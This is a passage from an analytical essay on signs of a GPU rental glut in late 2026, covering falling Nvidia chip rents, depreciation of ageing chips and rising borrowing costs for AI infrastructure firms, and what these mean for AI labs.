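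Reports from late November and early December 2026 suggest something like this may be starting with AI chips. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden surplus, and NOWnews' *AI算力市場變天？* relays the details. At one event for trading chip contracts, 59 per cent of participants wanted to sell and 23 per cent wanted to buy. Brokers also said some AI start-ups were quietly trying to offload capacity, according to The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need*.

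In late November, SpaceX cut the prices it charges smaller customers to rent Nvidia Blackwell GPUs, according to a SemiAnalysis report cited in Sen's *Elon Musk's SpaceX Slashes Nvidia Blackwell GPU Rental Rates*. But GPU rental prices had been rising for most of the year, according to figures from the venture capital firm a16z that Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* reported in October.

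| Rent for Nvidia chips | Change | Period | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several years' use of some of the most advanced chips | Down 30–40%, by one executive's account | Recent weeks, as of late November | NOWnews |
| Blackwell chips for three to five years | Down by up to 20%, in deals by one company | Compared with the October average | NOWnews |
| B200, by the hour | Down 8.8% | 8 to 24 November | NOWnews |
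| SpaceX's Blackwell chips, for smaller customers | Down 20–35% | Late November | Sen |
| B300, by the hour | Down 7% | End of October to November | The Business Times |
| B300, by the hour | Up 58% | November 2025 to November 2026 | The Business Times |
| H200 | Up 160% | January to October 2026 | Asianet Newsable |

The evidence for a lasting surplus is still thin. The largest price falls come from a few deals and sellers in a market where most contracts are private. TechCrunch reported on 3 December that three price indices had stayed fairly stable, although they mostly cover neoclouds, the specialist companies that rent out AI chips, rather than the hyperscalers that dominate the market. The Russian article *ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты Nvidia* (2026) reports that rents for some chips also fell by about 23 per cent early in 2026 and then recovered. It gives a smaller rise for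 the H200, 143 per cent.

Besides weak demand, new US restrictions could also explain the November falls, because they left Asian data centres that had expected Chinese tenants looking for American ones. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a commentator's newsletter, suggests the restrictions could free chips for Anthropic and OpenAI in the short term. Brockman, OpenAI's president, says the world still has far too little computing infrastructure, but he needs suppliers to keep building. The investor Michael Burry, known for betting against American mortgages before 2008, warns that prices could fall further.

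One of SpaceX's offers gives an idea of how much surviving labs could gain from cheaper compute. Sen reports that Anthropic will not renew its lease on about 50,000 H200 chips and that SpaceX is offering them for around $5 an hour each, compared with a market price of $6.53. At $5, the whole cluster costs about $2.2 billion a year instead of $2.9 billion. A lab that got the same discount on all its compute could rent about 30 per cent more for the same money. If its compute normally quadruples every year, that would equal a little over two months of growth. This would help, but it wouldn't make up for several years without new investment.

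Labs with long fixed-price contracts would gain the least. A new lab with some cash and no commitments might gain the most, as long as it could still find investors.

Falling rents could also encourage SpaceX to use more of its own chips to train Grok. Musk reportedly told engineers to put revenue per chip ahead of results on AI benchmarks, which suggests a shift from pursuing better models to renting out computing power. But if tenants pay less, SpaceX gives up less revenue by keeping the chips for training.

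Researchers would become easier to hire too. A lab with Anthropic's reserves, or a parent company like Alphabet, could choose from the staff of failing competitors. AGI research might then lose relatively few of its best people, although their new employers could move them to more profitable work, as Ford did with the engineers it hired from Argo AI.

### Ageing chips and cautious lenders

A company that survived a crash couldn't rely on cheap chips for as long as internet companies relied on cheap fibre, because chips age much faster. Some people in the industry think chips should be depreciated over only about three years, according to *Какая амортизация GPU?* (2026), while others assume a longer life. In late 2025, the investor Michael Burry accused the big cloud companies of using long lifetimes to make their costs look smaller, as 聯合新聞網's *算力仍缺、輝達舊款GPU 租賃價不降反升* (2026) recounts.

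Rental prices in 2026 favoured the companies, since even the six-year-old A100 cost more to rent in October than in January. But customers rented old chips because new ones were scarce. In a crash, customers could move to newer chips, which do more work for the same electricity, and the old ones could lose value quickly.

Nobody has a good record of predicting GPU rental prices. Techzine's *GPU prices are sky-high, but poised to collapse* reported in 2025 that the price of one service using the H100 chip had fallen 88 per cent in 20 months. Cast AI, the software company that supplied the figure, expected further sharp falls, but rental prices rose for most of 2026.

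Borrowing costs may be a more immediate problem than ageing. In November 2026 the yield on CoreWeave's bonds due in 2031 rose to almost 18 per cent, according to Reuters' *AI stocks slide as investors weigh rising costs of infrastructure buildout*, and the cost of insuring the debts of Oracle, Alphabet, SpaceX and CoreWeave reached record levels. A company that borrows $1 billion for chips and repays a quarter of the loan each year would owe lenders $330 million in the first year at 8 per cent interest and $430 million at 18 per cent, before paying for electricity and staff. If rents were also falling, it would probably not buy the chips.

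Lenders are still lending, but they care more about who will pay to rent the chips. In *The Pump Before the Dump*, the commentator Waters (2026) points to a $4.5 billion loan that banks were arranging for CoreWeave, secured by chips and tied to a contract with Meta. In his view, the banks were relying on Meta's credit, not CoreWeave's. Nvidia has also become more careful, cutting its commitments to neoclouds from $36 billion to $32 billion and making them conditional on the neoclouds finding finance.

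The venture investor Alex Davis had warned of this danger a year earlier in a letter quoted by Fortune (2025). He thought large technology companies could pay the upfront cost of data centres, while speculative landlords depended on short-term finance and on customers they might never find.

If lenders withdrew, labs could rent existing chips cheaply for a while, but they would face a shortage once those chips wore out or became outdated, unless construction had restarted. Companies with cash or good credit, such as Microsoft and Alphabet, would be best placed to keep building through the slump. An independent lab that survived the crash might then depend on one of them for its next generation of chips.
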